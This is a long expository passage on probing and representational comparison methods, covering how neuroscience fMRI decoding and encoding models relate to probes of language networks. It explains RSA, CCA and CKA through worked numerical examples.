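Today's large language models are mostly decoders like GPT, which process each word using only the words before it. This changes what a layer-by-layer study can find. In Tenney's television network example, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", a decoder's vector for "today" can't include information from "blacked out". If the model resolves the ambiguity, the evidence must be in the vectors of later words. Someya and colleagues chose BERT because their method follows a tree from layer to layer but not from word to word, though they also applied it to GPT-2.

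The advantage of the middle layers has held up well in newer models. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks, which test how useful a vector is as a summary of a text. They tested transformers and state-space models, a newer design that, like an RNN, carries a summary forward as it processes text. Intermediate layers consistently provided better features than the last layer, which is the one usually used. Skean and colleagues explain this as a balance between compressing the input and preserving information about it. Peters and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that the top layers specialise in predicting words.

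This result doesn't show that decoders follow the order of the classical pipeline, because a middle layer could give the best summary of a text whether grammar became readable before coreference or at the same time. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, reports that intermediate layers often match brain recordings best as well. It also describes a study of multilingual models in which the representations of different languages became more alike until about three-quarters of the way through the layers, then less alike. According to the review, this suggests that the first and last layers deal more with the particular language and the middle ones with concepts.

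The best layer to probe also depends on the property. In the 2025 study of arithmetic errors, the correct result could be decoded only from deep layers, so probing only the middle layers could have missed it.

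## Did probing come from the decoding of brain activity?

When Köhn trained classifiers on word embeddings in 2015, neuroscientists had been training similar classifiers on brain recordings for more than ten years. In 2021, Ivanova and colleagues wrote that the idea of probing "originated in neuroscience" and that several research groups later introduced it to artificial networks. Belinkov's review from the same year starts its history of the method with word embeddings and does not mention the brain studies there. The two methods have a lot in common, but that alone doesn't show that language researchers learned theirs from neuroscientists.

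### From single voxels to patterns

Most of the brain studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. The oxygen level in a part of the brain rises a few seconds after the neurons there become more active. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often about 3 mm wide, and records a number for each one every two seconds or so. A voxel is much coarser than a unit in an artificial network. In the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, a typical voxel contains something like 40,000 neurons, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*

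The standard analysis tests each voxel separately, for example to see whether it responds more to faces than to houses. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* points out that such tests are better at showing where in the brain something happens than how. They can also miss information completely. Tong and Pratte (2012), in *Decoding Patterns of Human Brain Activity*, explain that two voxels together can distinguish conditions that neither distinguishes well alone. Here is a case with invented numbers:

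| Picture | Voxel A | Voxel B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| face | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| face | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| face | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| house | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| house | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| house | 7 | 8 | −1 |

The two voxels rise and fall together, perhaps because the participant is more alert at some times. No cut-off on either voxel alone classifies more than four of the six pictures correctly, and their average doesn't help, because it takes the same three values for faces and houses. But A − B is always 1 for a face and −1 for a house. This difference is a weighted sum with weights of 1 and −1, so a linear classifier could learn it. Neuroscientists call this approach multi-voxel pattern analysis.

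### Objects and angles

In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues used patterns of brain activity to test a theory of how the brain recognises objects. They thought that the representation of every category was spread over much of the underside of the temporal lobe, and that weak responses were part of it. Some other researchers thought that this region had a few specialised areas, such as one for faces.

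Six participants looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. The researchers divided each participant's scans into even and odd runs and compared the categories two at a time. If the pattern for chairs in the even runs correlated more strongly with the pattern for chairs in the odd runs than with the pattern for shoes, they counted chairs as correctly identified. They identified the category correctly in 96% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. They then removed every voxel that had responded most strongly to either of the two categories, and accuracy fell only to 94%. Even when they used only the area that responded most strongly to faces, they identified the category with 83% accuracy.

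These results count against the idea that the face area carries information only about faces. Haxby and colleagues went further and concluded that small responses are integral to how the brain represents an object. The correlations don't establish this, because information can be present in a response without the rest of the brain using it. Haxby and colleagues left open how brain damage could destroy the ability to recognise faces but not other things if information about every category is so widespread.

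Their method compared patterns directly, without training a classifier. Two years later Cox and Savoy, in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"* (2003), trained linear discriminant analysis and support vector machines, two standard kinds of classifier, to distinguish ten categories of object from as little as 20 seconds of data. The classifiers did equally well on scans from the same session and on scans of the same person taken more than a week later. They were most accurate when their input included the lower visual areas, which respond to simple properties such as edges, but they still performed well above chance using only the higher, object-selective areas.

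Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, tried to decode the angle of the lines a person was viewing, a detail that seemed too fine for fMRI. In monkeys, the visual cortex contains columns of neurons that respond best to lines at a particular angle. The columns are only 0.3 to 0.5 mm wide, so a 3 mm voxel contains many columns that respond best to different angles. Kamitani and Tong suspected that the mixture would be slightly uneven, so each voxel would respond a little more to some angles than to others, and a classifier could combine these small differences across voxels.

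Four participants viewed striped patterns at eight angles, 22.5° apart, for 16 seconds at a time. For each angle, a detector computed a weighted sum of 400 voxels from the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, with weights set by a linear support vector machine. The decoder chose the angle whose detector gave the highest value. On scanning runs not used for training, its root-mean-square error was 17.9°, 21.0°, 22.2° and 31.2° for the four participants, compared with 52.8° for random guessing. For two participants scanned on days 31 or 40 days apart, a decoder trained on data from one day did almost as well on data from the other.

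A simple calculation shows how weak preferences can add up. Suppose that each voxel's average response differs by $\delta$ between two angles, and that its noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and is independent of the noise in other voxels. If the classifier adds up $n$ voxels, with a minus sign for those that prefer the second angle, the difference grows to $n\delta$ but the noise only to $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. The ratio of the two is

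$$\frac{n\delta}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

If $\delta$ is a tenth of $\sigma$ and the noise is normally distributed, decoding from one voxel is correct 52% of the time, and decoding from 400 voxels is correct 84% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because neighbouring voxels in a real brain share some of their noise.

Researchers disagreed about which signal the decoder used to identify the angle. Kamitani and Tong thought it came mostly from the uneven mixture of columns, while others attributed it to a coarser pattern in which parts of V1 prefer lines that radiate from the centre of gaze. Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, found voxels with opposite preferences intermingled in a small patch of V1, which the coarse pattern cannot fully explain.

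Researchers still use the technique. Kamitani and Tong found that angles were harder to decode in later visual areas, with errors of about 30° in V1 and V2 and 46° in V4. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) reports a less steady decline in macaques. In one animal, support vector machines distinguished two angles with 66.1% accuracy in V1 and 57.5% in V3, but 63.8% in TEO, a later area involved in recognising objects.

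### Predicting brain activity from text

All these studies worked backwards from brain activity to what the participant was looking at. Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, built a model that worked in the opposite direction and used text as its source of information about meaning. In a corpus of a trillion words, they measured how often a noun occurs together with each of 25 verbs of perception and action, such as "taste". The predicted activity of voxel $v$ for the noun $w$ is then

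$$\hat{y}_v(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{25} c_{vi} f_i(w)$$

where $f_i(w)$ is the noun's score for verb $i$ and $c_{vi}$ is a weight that the model learns from brain scans. Once it has the weights, the model can predict a pattern of activity for any concrete noun in the corpus, including nouns that nobody has thought about in a scanner.

The test used 60 nouns and nine participants, with a separate model for each person. HospiMedica's *Computational modeling and fMRI demonstrate how the brain represents meaning* describes how the researchers trained each model on 58 of the nouns and used it to predict the patterns for the other two. They then checked whether the two predictions fit the observed patterns better when matched to the correct nouns than when swapped. The matching was correct 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is good evidence that the text contained information relevant to the brain's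 response, but the test is fairly easy. If one noun is an animal and the other a tool, a model that captures only this difference may match both correctly.

The study brought brain data into language research. By 2010, computational linguists were using its scans to compare ways of extracting word features from text, judging each set of features by how well it predicted brain activity. Bullinaria and Levy (2013), in *Limiting Factors for Mapping Corpus-Based Semantic Representations to Brain Activity*, noted that researchers in several earlier studies had fitted linear maps that predicted brain activity from such features better than chance.

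Neuroscientists call a model like Kamitani and Tong's a decoder, and one like Mitchell's an encoding model, because it predicts brain activity from properties of the stimulus. The two approaches can also be combined. Tong and Pratte describe a 2008 study in which Kendrick Kay and colleagues used more than 1,000 photographs to learn what each voxel in the visual cortex responds to. They then predicted the activity for 120 new pictures and identified which one a participant was viewing by finding the prediction closest to the actual scan.

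The direction does matter for some purposes, though. Ivanova and colleagues, drawing on a 2011 review by Thomas Naselaris and colleagues, explain that a decoder shows whether a property can be predicted from the activity but does not account for what else affects the activity. An encoding model shows how much of the activity the property explains. For example, a layer might have ten units that vary by equal amounts, nine with the sounds of the words and one with their grammar. A decoder could recover either property perfectly by using only the units that vary with it. An encoding model based on sounds would explain 90% of the variation in the layer, and one based on grammar only 10%. The equal decoding scores would not show that the layer mostly represents sound.

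### What can go wrong with decoding

Tong and Pratte describe a computer that correctly identifies which painting a person in a scanner is looking at. They say this is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone could do the same by looking over the person's shoulder. The computer could identify the painting just as well from activity in the retina, even if the person were in a deep coma.

This is the problem of "decoding from the retina", and the data processing inequality behind it has a short proof. Let $Z$ be the category of the picture, $R$ the activity of the retina and $C$ the activity of the cortex, and suppose that $C$ depends on $Z$ only through $R$. The information that $R$ and $C$ together carry about $Z$ can be split up in two ways:

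$$I(Z; R, C) = I(Z; R) + I(Z; C \mid R) = I(Z; C) + I(Z; R \mid C)$$

Once $R$ is known, $C$ provides no further information about $Z$, so $I(Z; C \mid R) = 0$. This leaves $I(Z; R) = I(Z; C) + I(Z; R \mid C)$, and since $I(Z; R \mid C)$ is never negative, $I(Z; R) \geq I(Z; C)$. So the cortex cannot contain more information about the picture than the retina does. Ivanova and colleagues say only that the brain's perceptual regions may form the kind of chain the theorem requires.

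The cortex can put the information in a more convenient form, as Kamitani and Tong demonstrated. They shifted the stripes at random with each flash, so that any given pixel was black as often as white at every angle. A weighted sum of the pixels therefore had the same average at every angle, and their linear detectors did poorly on the images themselves. The same kind of detector worked well after the researchers passed the images through filters that respond to edges, followed by a nonlinear step. A linear decoder's success on brain activity was thus a sign that the brain had already done some nonlinear processing.

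A nonlinear decoder could have done that processing itself, so Kamitani and Tong warned in 2005 that the results of flexible decoders may reflect the decoding algorithm instead of the brain. Tong and Pratte's example is a complex classifier that detects a cartoon of Bart Simpson from retinal activity, although the retina has no Bart Simpson detector. NLP researchers later had much the same argument about MLP probes.

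Even a linear decoder can succeed for the wrong reason. In 2019 Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argued that decodability is a poor guide to what the brain represents. According to Ivanova and colleagues, their argument was that artefacts in the data often explain a decoder's success. For example, Kamitani and Tong's participants might have moved their eyes slightly differently for each angle, and the decoder might have detected those movements. To check, Kamitani and Tong showed separate patterns to the left and right of where the participants were looking. Each half of the brain processes the opposite side of the visual field, whereas an eye movement would affect both halves. Eye movements therefore could not explain why activity in one hemisphere identified the angle on the opposite side with 96.1% accuracy but the angle on the same side with only 54.9%, close to the 50% expected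 by chance.

A well-known warning about the standard voxel-by-voxel analysis comes from a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, nominally asking it to judge their emotions. The analysis found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which warns of similar errors in research on AI models, attributes the result to a failure to correct for multiple comparisons.

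If an analysis tests 50,000 voxels, none of which responds to the photographs, and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, about 50 voxels will pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false result at 5%, each voxel must pass a threshold of $0.05/50{,}000$, or one in a million, which lowers the expected number of false results from 50 to 0.05. The salmon's apparent responses disappear with an adequate correction, but a strict threshold can also hide weak responses in a living brain.

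A single classifier trained on a whole region produces one score, so researchers don't have to test every voxel separately. But if they train classifiers on many regions, or probes on many layers, they are again running many tests, and the best score may be high by chance unless they correct for this or check the result on fresh test data.

### Borrowing or independent invention?

Neuroscientists used the method first. To support their history, Ivanova and colleagues list Cox and Savoy, Kamitani and Tong, and Mitchell's group, followed by four studies of artificial networks from 2016. But they cite no evidence that the later researchers took the idea from the earlier ones, and the dates fit independent invention as well as they fit borrowing.

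The best evidence of a connection comes from the 2015 study of countries and cities by Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, who acknowledged that they shared a method with Mitchell's group. In both studies, a trained model used numbers that summarised a word's contexts to predict something measured outside the text, such as brain activity or a country's latitude. This links at least one of the first probing papers to brain research, but the link is to an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from word features. Probes more closely resemble the decoding studies, because both predict a property from the internal activity of the system under study.

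Other early probing researchers gave problems in their own field as the reason for their work. Köhn and Adi's group were dissatisfied with the existing tests of word and sentence vectors, and Shi's group wanted to know how much grammar a translation network had learned without explicit instruction. They didn't need to get a classifier from neuroscience either. Kamitani and Tong described theirs as a machine learning algorithm and said that several others would have given similar results, so the neuroscientists had themselves taken this part of the method from computer science. The groups working in 2016 also used at least four names for the technique, which is easier to explain if they arrived at it separately than if they were all following the same example. Some may have been influenced by neuroscience without mentioning it, but independent invention is plausible for most of them.

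Some methods were clearly borrowed from neuroscience. In 2013 Cowell and Cottrell trained a neural network on six categories of photographs from an earlier fMRI study, then applied multi-voxel pattern analysis to the activations of its object-encoding layer, as if they were brain scans. Their results were consistent both with Haxby's findings and with a 2002 study that seemed to contradict them. If one network can produce both sets of findings, they may not be enough to choose between the theories that researchers drew from them. Cowell and Cottrell wanted to improve the interpretation of fMRI, though, not to find out what a language network had learned. Representational similarity analysis, a method for comparing patterns without a probe, also came from neuroscience, and Belinkov cites its origin there.

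Ivanova and colleagues are therefore right about which field came first, but they do not document the transfer that the word "introduced" suggests. Most likely, the two fields faced the same problem, long lists of numbers with no labels, and each solved it with standard classifiers.

### Five goals for a probe

Ivanova and colleagues did borrow from neuroscience in their own paper. NLP researchers were then arguing about how powerful a probe should be, and Ivanova and colleagues answered that this depends on the probe's purpose. They listed five goals, drawing partly on a paper that Ivanova had written with neuroscientists. They recommended that researchers state their goal, then use it to choose the probe's direction (decoder or encoder) and its expressivity (how complicated a relationship it can learn).

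| Goal | Direction | Expressivity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether a property is predictable at all | decoder | unlimited | predicting a clinical disorder from brain data |
| Compare sets of features | preferably encoder | can be unlimited, with precautions | comparing features of grammar and meaning as predictors of brain activity |
| Guide an intervention | either | no theoretical limit | finding the activity linked to a property, then removing it |
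| Test whether the system could easily use a property | decoder | limited to what the next stage could compute | linear probes of a brain region |
| Discover how the system organises information | either | as simple as possible | Hewitt and Manning's structural probe |

For the first goal, a more powerful decoder is better, because limiting its expressivity can only lower the score. But the result does not show whether the system uses the property or which layer computed it.

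Feature sets that are being compared should be similar in complexity. A set that lists every letter of every word will almost certainly predict a network's activations better than a set with only grammatical labels, but this would reveal little about the network. If one set completely determines another, an encoder with unlimited expressivity could also compute the second set from the first, so it could not show that the second was a better description.

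Probes can guide interventions by identifying which activity to change. But even a successful intervention does not show where the network does the relevant processing. If an experimenter removes information about parts of speech from an early layer, the network may do worse even if the layers that process parts of speech come much later. Ivanova and colleagues also mention the idea that simpler probes are more likely to find features the network uses, but say that nobody had shown this systematically.

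The fourth goal is the usual reason for preferring linear probes, but a linear probe only approximates the next stage of processing, both in the brain and in a language network. The branches of a single neuron can perform nonlinear computations on their input, so the next brain region may use information that a linear probe misses. Ivanova and colleagues ask researchers to justify the limits they place on a probe, but give no rule for setting them. They suggest measuring how complex a probe must be to extract the property, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

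For the last goal, the form of the probe is the hypothesis. Hewitt and Manning's probe tests a simple relationship between squared distances and the parse tree, which is why its success is interesting. If a large neural network produced the same trees from the same vectors, that would not show that the vectors had this geometry.

Ivanova and colleagues noted that the vast majority of probes for artificial networks were decoders, whereas neuroscientists routinely used both decoding and encoding models. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using neuroscience methods to study AI systems and applying AI interpretability methods in neuroscience.

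## How are the representations of networks and brains compared without a probe?

A probe tests for a property that a researcher has chosen and labelled in advance. Sometimes researchers instead want to know whether two systems, such as two networks or a network and a brain region, represent the same stimuli in a similar way. The units of one system usually can't be matched one to one with the units of the other. A layer of BERT-base has 768 units per word, while a brain region might have 400 voxels. Even two networks of the same design end up with different units if their training starts from different random weights. In *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, Kriegeskorte (2009) expects brains to differ in the same way, with fine patterns of activity as individual as fingerprints even in corresponding regions of two animals of the same species.

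Researchers usually compare the distances between each system's responses to different stimuli. If a network and a brain both respond similarly to "dog" and "cat" but differently to "car", their representations of these three stimuli have a similar structure, whatever units each system has.

### An answer to two philosophers

A dispute in philosophy led researchers to apply this idea to artificial networks. In 1989 Paul Churchland argued that a network represents similar meanings with activation vectors that are close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that we could never tell whether two networks had the same space of meanings, because we would first have to know that their dimensions meant the same thing. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that two networks represent a set of inputs in the same way if the distances between the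 activation vectors for those inputs are the same in both, up to an overall scale, whatever the dimensions mean.

Laakso and Cottrell also wanted a numerical measure of how similar two networks' representations were. Since Elman's time, researchers had compared networks by looking at trees of clusters, but Laakso and Cottrell knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two trees were. So for each network, they calculated the distance between its representations of every pair of inputs, then correlated the two lists of distances.

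Laakso and Cottrell tested this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in one of four codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three of the codes were based on measurements of light at twelve wavelengths. The fourth gave each sample's position in a list ordered by colour. For each code, they trained five networks from different random weights. The distances in the hidden layers correlated at more than 0.87 between networks with the same code, and at more than 0.8 between networks with different wavelength codes.

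In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes with the same code still correlated at 0.93 on average, but networks with a wavelength code correlated with networks with the list code at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this low correlation to shorter training. But the wavelength codes were already fairly similar to each other before training, while the list code was almost unrelated to them, so this comparison was the hardest test of their claim about different "species". The evidence is much better for networks that differ in size or starting weights than for networks with very different inputs.

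### Representational similarity analysis

Laakso and Cottrell published a longer article in 2000. By then, neuroscientists had also begun to study similarities between brain patterns, drawing on decades of psychologists' work on how people judge similarity. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) turned the idea into a general method for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA). They wanted to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models, which have no units in common. In this case, a method for artificial networks was published before the standard one in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte's 2009 review cites Laakso and Cottrell among the related work, but the citation does not show that the neuroscientists got the idea from them.

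The method has four steps:

1. Present the same $n$ stimuli to both systems and record the activity pattern for each stimulus.
2. For each system, calculate how different the patterns are for every pair of stimuli. The results form an $n \times n$ table called a representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. Keep only the numbers above the diagonal. The diagonal compares each stimulus with itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half. This leaves $n(n-1)/2$ numbers.
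4. Correlate the two lists of numbers.

Suppose we show four pictures to a network with two units and to a person whose brain region has three voxels. The numbers are invented.

| Picture | Network (two units) | Brain region (three voxels) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| cat | (3, 0) | (0, 3, 4) |
| car | (0, 4) | (6, 6, 2) |
| bus | (3, 4) | (6, 0, 2) |

With ordinary straight-line distances, and the pictures in the same order, the two matrices are

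$$D_{\text{net}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 4 & 5 \\ 3 & 0 & 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 & 0 & 3 \\ 5 & 4 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad D_{\text{brain}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 & 7 & 7 \\ 4 & 0 & 7 & 7 \\ 7 & 7 & 0 & 6 \\ 7 & 7 & 6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The upper triangles are (3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3) and (4, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6). Their means are 4 and 6.33. The products of the deviations from these means add up to 4, and the squared deviations add up to 4 and 7.33, so the correlation is

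$$r = \frac{4}{\sqrt{4 \times 7.33}} = 0.74$$

To check whether a result as high as 0.74 could occur by chance, researchers usually shuffle the names of the stimuli in one system and repeat the calculation. Four pictures can be put in 24 orders, and eight of these, including the correct one, give 0.74, so a result this high would occur by chance one time in three. Real studies use many more stimuli; 200 stimuli, for example, form 19,900 pairs.

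Researchers can measure difference in other ways. Kriegeskorte describes using 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, which is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together and 2 for exact opposites. Many studies also compare the matrices by rank, so only the order of the distances matters.

In one of the first applications, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures to humans in a scanner and to monkeys with electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The two species' matrices were correlated, even though the human recordings came from voxels and the monkey recordings from single neurons. Several computational models of vision matched the region poorly. Human faces were more distinct from one another in the human region, though, and monkey and ape faces were more distinct from one another in the monkey region.

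A classifier could not have made this comparison directly, because it needs categories, whereas RSA treats each picture as a separate case. But *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that the full matrix of distances captures what information any linear decoder could read, because the distances determine the positions of the points up to a shift, rotation or reflection. If a rotation $U$ turns every vector $h$ into $Uh$, changing a linear probe's weights from $w$ to $Uw$ gives the same answers, since $(Uw) \cdot (Uh) = w \cdot h$. The last step of RSA loses most of that information by reducing two matrices to one correlation.

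### Syntax trees and sentence vectors

RSA was useful to language researchers because it can compare vectors with things that are not vectors, such as parse trees. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019), published in the same year as Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, compared a network's vectors for whole sentences with the sentences' parse trees. This required only a measure of how similar two trees are, not a learned map from vectors to trees.

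Chrupała and Alishahi used a tree kernel, which counts the fragments that two trees share. The tree for "the apple" has six fragments. Two are the single words with their parts of speech. The other four contain the rule that a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun, with neither word, only "the", only "apple", or both filled in. "The pear" also has six fragments and shares three of them with "the apple". To stop large trees from scoring higher just because of their size, they divided the number of shared fragments by the geometric mean of the two trees' own totals. For these two phrases, the score is $3/\sqrt{6 \times 6} = 0.5$.

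For English, Chrupała and Alishahi first replaced every word with the same symbol so that only structure mattered, and these two phrases would count as identical. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the weight of large fragments. They count fully at $\lambda = 1$, which makes the comparison stricter, and count less at lower values.

They applied RSA to 2,002 English sentences and two trained encoders, BERT-large and InferSent. InferSent is an LSTM trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They also tried a variant, $\text{RSA}_{\text{regress}}$, which describes each sentence by its similarity to 200 reference sentences and fits a linear regression from one system's similarities to the other's. The regression makes this variant partly a probe. All the scores in the table are correlations.

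| Sentence representation | RSA, $\lambda = 0.5$ | RSA, $\lambda = 1$ | $\text{RSA}_{\text{regress}}$, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| InferSent, random weights | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| BERT, random weights, best layer | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| BERT, trained, best layer | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| BERT, trained, last layer | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

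Word counts contain no word order, but they correlate at 0.18 with the trees on the looser comparison, because sentences of similar length, or with similar numbers of articles and prepositions, tend to have similar trees. The stricter comparison removes this correlation, and only the trained encoders score above zero. Their scores are low, so syntax accounts for only a small part of how these vectors are arranged. BERT's scores peak between layers 15 and 22 of 24, depending on the measure, and then fall. Hewitt and Manning's probe did best on layer 15 of the same model.

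Chrupała and Alishahi had first tested their methods on LSTMs that read arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), where RSA and probing can disagree. In a network trained to compute the value of an expression, a linear probe predicted the depth of the expression's tree with a correlation of 0.70, but RSA gave only 0.05. The probe can use any small part of the vector that varies with depth, while RSA compares whole vectors. The probe's correlation was even higher, 0.80, on an untrained network, so its score on the trained network is not evidence that the network learned about depth during training.

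RSA also needs an untrained network for comparison. The untrained network's correlation with the tree kernel was −0.33, so zero was not the right baseline. A network trained to rewrite expressions with the operators in front scored 0.53. Chrupała and Alishahi argue that the difference between the two scores, 0.86, is a better estimate of the effect of training than 0.53 alone.

### Which noun is in the verb's vector?

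Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, used RSA to choose between hypotheses about a single network. In "The doctors by the cars are ugly", BERT's vector for "are" could reflect the subject, "doctors", or the nearer noun, "cars". They built an artificial representation for each possibility by joining the GloVe embedding of the verb to that of one of the nouns. A third representation, the null model, used a random noun that was not in the sentence. They then compared the distances in each representation with those between BERT's verb vectors, using 100 samples of 200 sentences for each comparison.

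| Sentences | Word studied | Correct noun | Other noun | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctors by the cars are ugly" | verb | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| The same with a relative clause | verb | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| "The person believes that the politician loves himself" | pronoun | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| "The person believes that the politician loves him" | pronoun | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

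Even the random noun scores well because all three representations include the verb or pronoun itself, so only the differences between scores matter. The correct noun always scores highest, even though the subject is farther from the verb than the other noun. Position can't explain the pronoun results either, because the correct noun comes second with "himself" and first with "him".

The differences are consistent but small. Lepori and McCoy report p-values below 0.001, but they drew all 100 samples for each row from fewer than 1,900 sentences, so the samples overlap heavily. The tests show that the order is stable within these artificial sentences, but not whether it would hold in ordinary text.

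Lepori and McCoy also used the method on whole sentences. BERT's sentence vectors matched the main verb best, as linguists who treat the verb as the head of the sentence would expect. In simple sentences with an object, the verb scored 0.301, the object 0.185 and the subject 0.113. They could not explain why the object scored higher than the subject.

They had tried classifiers for the same questions, with little success. One likely reason is that a word's vector can contain some information about every other word in the sentence, so a classifier may detect all of those words. RSA is better suited to comparing how strongly each word affects the vector.

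### Canonical correlation and centred kernel alignment

Machine learning researchers developed their own ways of comparing networks. One uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a weighted sum of the units in each system so that the two sums correlate as highly as possible over the stimuli. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The similarity score is the average correlation across all the pairs.

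Some directions in a layer vary very little and are mostly noise, so Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, keep only the directions that account for most of the variation, usually 99%, before applying CCA. In an image network, they found that 25 directions chosen this way gave nearly the same accuracy as a whole layer of 512 units. They also compared each layer during training with its final state and concluded that the lower layers generally settle first.

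CCA can overstate similarity. In the example with four pictures, the network's second unit is two-thirds of the first voxel. The network's first unit is $0.75v_3 - 0.5v_2 + 1.5$, where $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the other two voxels. CCA would therefore report a perfect similarity of 1. But almost any three voxels would give the same result, because weighted sums of three independent lists of four numbers, plus a constant, can reproduce any list of four numbers.

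Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this point in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. CCA ignores any invertible linear transformation, including those that stretch some directions and shrink others. Any measure with this property gives the same score to all representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are stimuli. Some layers have more units than the whole training set has examples.

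They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two systems' activations, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's mean. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in a matrix. The top line multiplies every unit in one system by every unit in the other across the stimuli, then squares and adds the results. It can also be written as a comparison of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, two tables of similarities between stimuli, so CKA is a close relative of RSA. The bottom line keeps the score between 0 and 1.

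In the example, the numerator is 576 + 81 + 36 = 693 and the denominator is about 753, so CKA is 0.92. The same data give 0.74 with RSA and 1 with CCA, so a similarity score can't be interpreted without knowing which measure produced it.

To decide between the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same design, each starting from different random weights. For each layer, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another network, which should be the corresponding layer.

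| Measure | Differences it ignores, besides overall scale | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear transformation | 1.4% |
| SVCCA | the same, if it keeps the same directions | 9.9% |
| Linear regression | any invertible linear transformation of the predicting system; only rotations and reflections of the other | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | rotations and reflections | 99.3% |

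This is a strong result for image networks, but in transformers trained for translation, all the measures did reasonably well and CKA had only a slight advantage over some of them. Even so, the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts CKA among the most widely used measures.

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to find wasted layers. When they made an image network eight times deeper, more than half of its layers became very similar to the last one. They confirmed this with a linear probe on each layer, and the probe's accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

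CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most. In the invented example, 576 of the 693 in the top line, or 83%, comes from the difference between animals and vehicles. Kornblith and colleagues found the same pattern in two real image networks, which agreed mainly in the directions of greatest variation. Near the output there were about ten of these directions, the same as the number of image categories. Two networks could therefore score highly because both separate the categories, even if they differ in everything else they represent.

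CKA can also be high for two unrelated systems when there are few stimuli and many units. Random vectors with thousands of numbers are all nearly the same length and nearly perpendicular. The tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ then look alike because both have large, almost equal numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. RSA avoids this by leaving out the diagonal. Brain studies often have few stimuli and many voxels, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the problem.

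### When two systems agree for different reasons

A more basic objection to all these measures is that their results can depend on which sentences we test. Imagine that one system represents only the length of a sentence and another only the depth of its grammatical tree. We test them on two short sentences with shallow trees and two long sentences with deep trees. Both systems place the short sentences together, the long ones together and the two groups apart, so RSA gives a correlation of 1. If we instead use one sentence of each combination (short and shallow, short and deep, long and shallow, long and deep), the correlation falls to −0.5, although the systems have not changed. In ordinary text, longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so we would be more likely to get the misleading result.

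Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that such mistakes could explain why studies comparing deep networks with primate visual systems have reached contradictory conclusions. Researchers infer similar mechanisms from similar distances, which isn't valid when the stimuli have many correlated properties.

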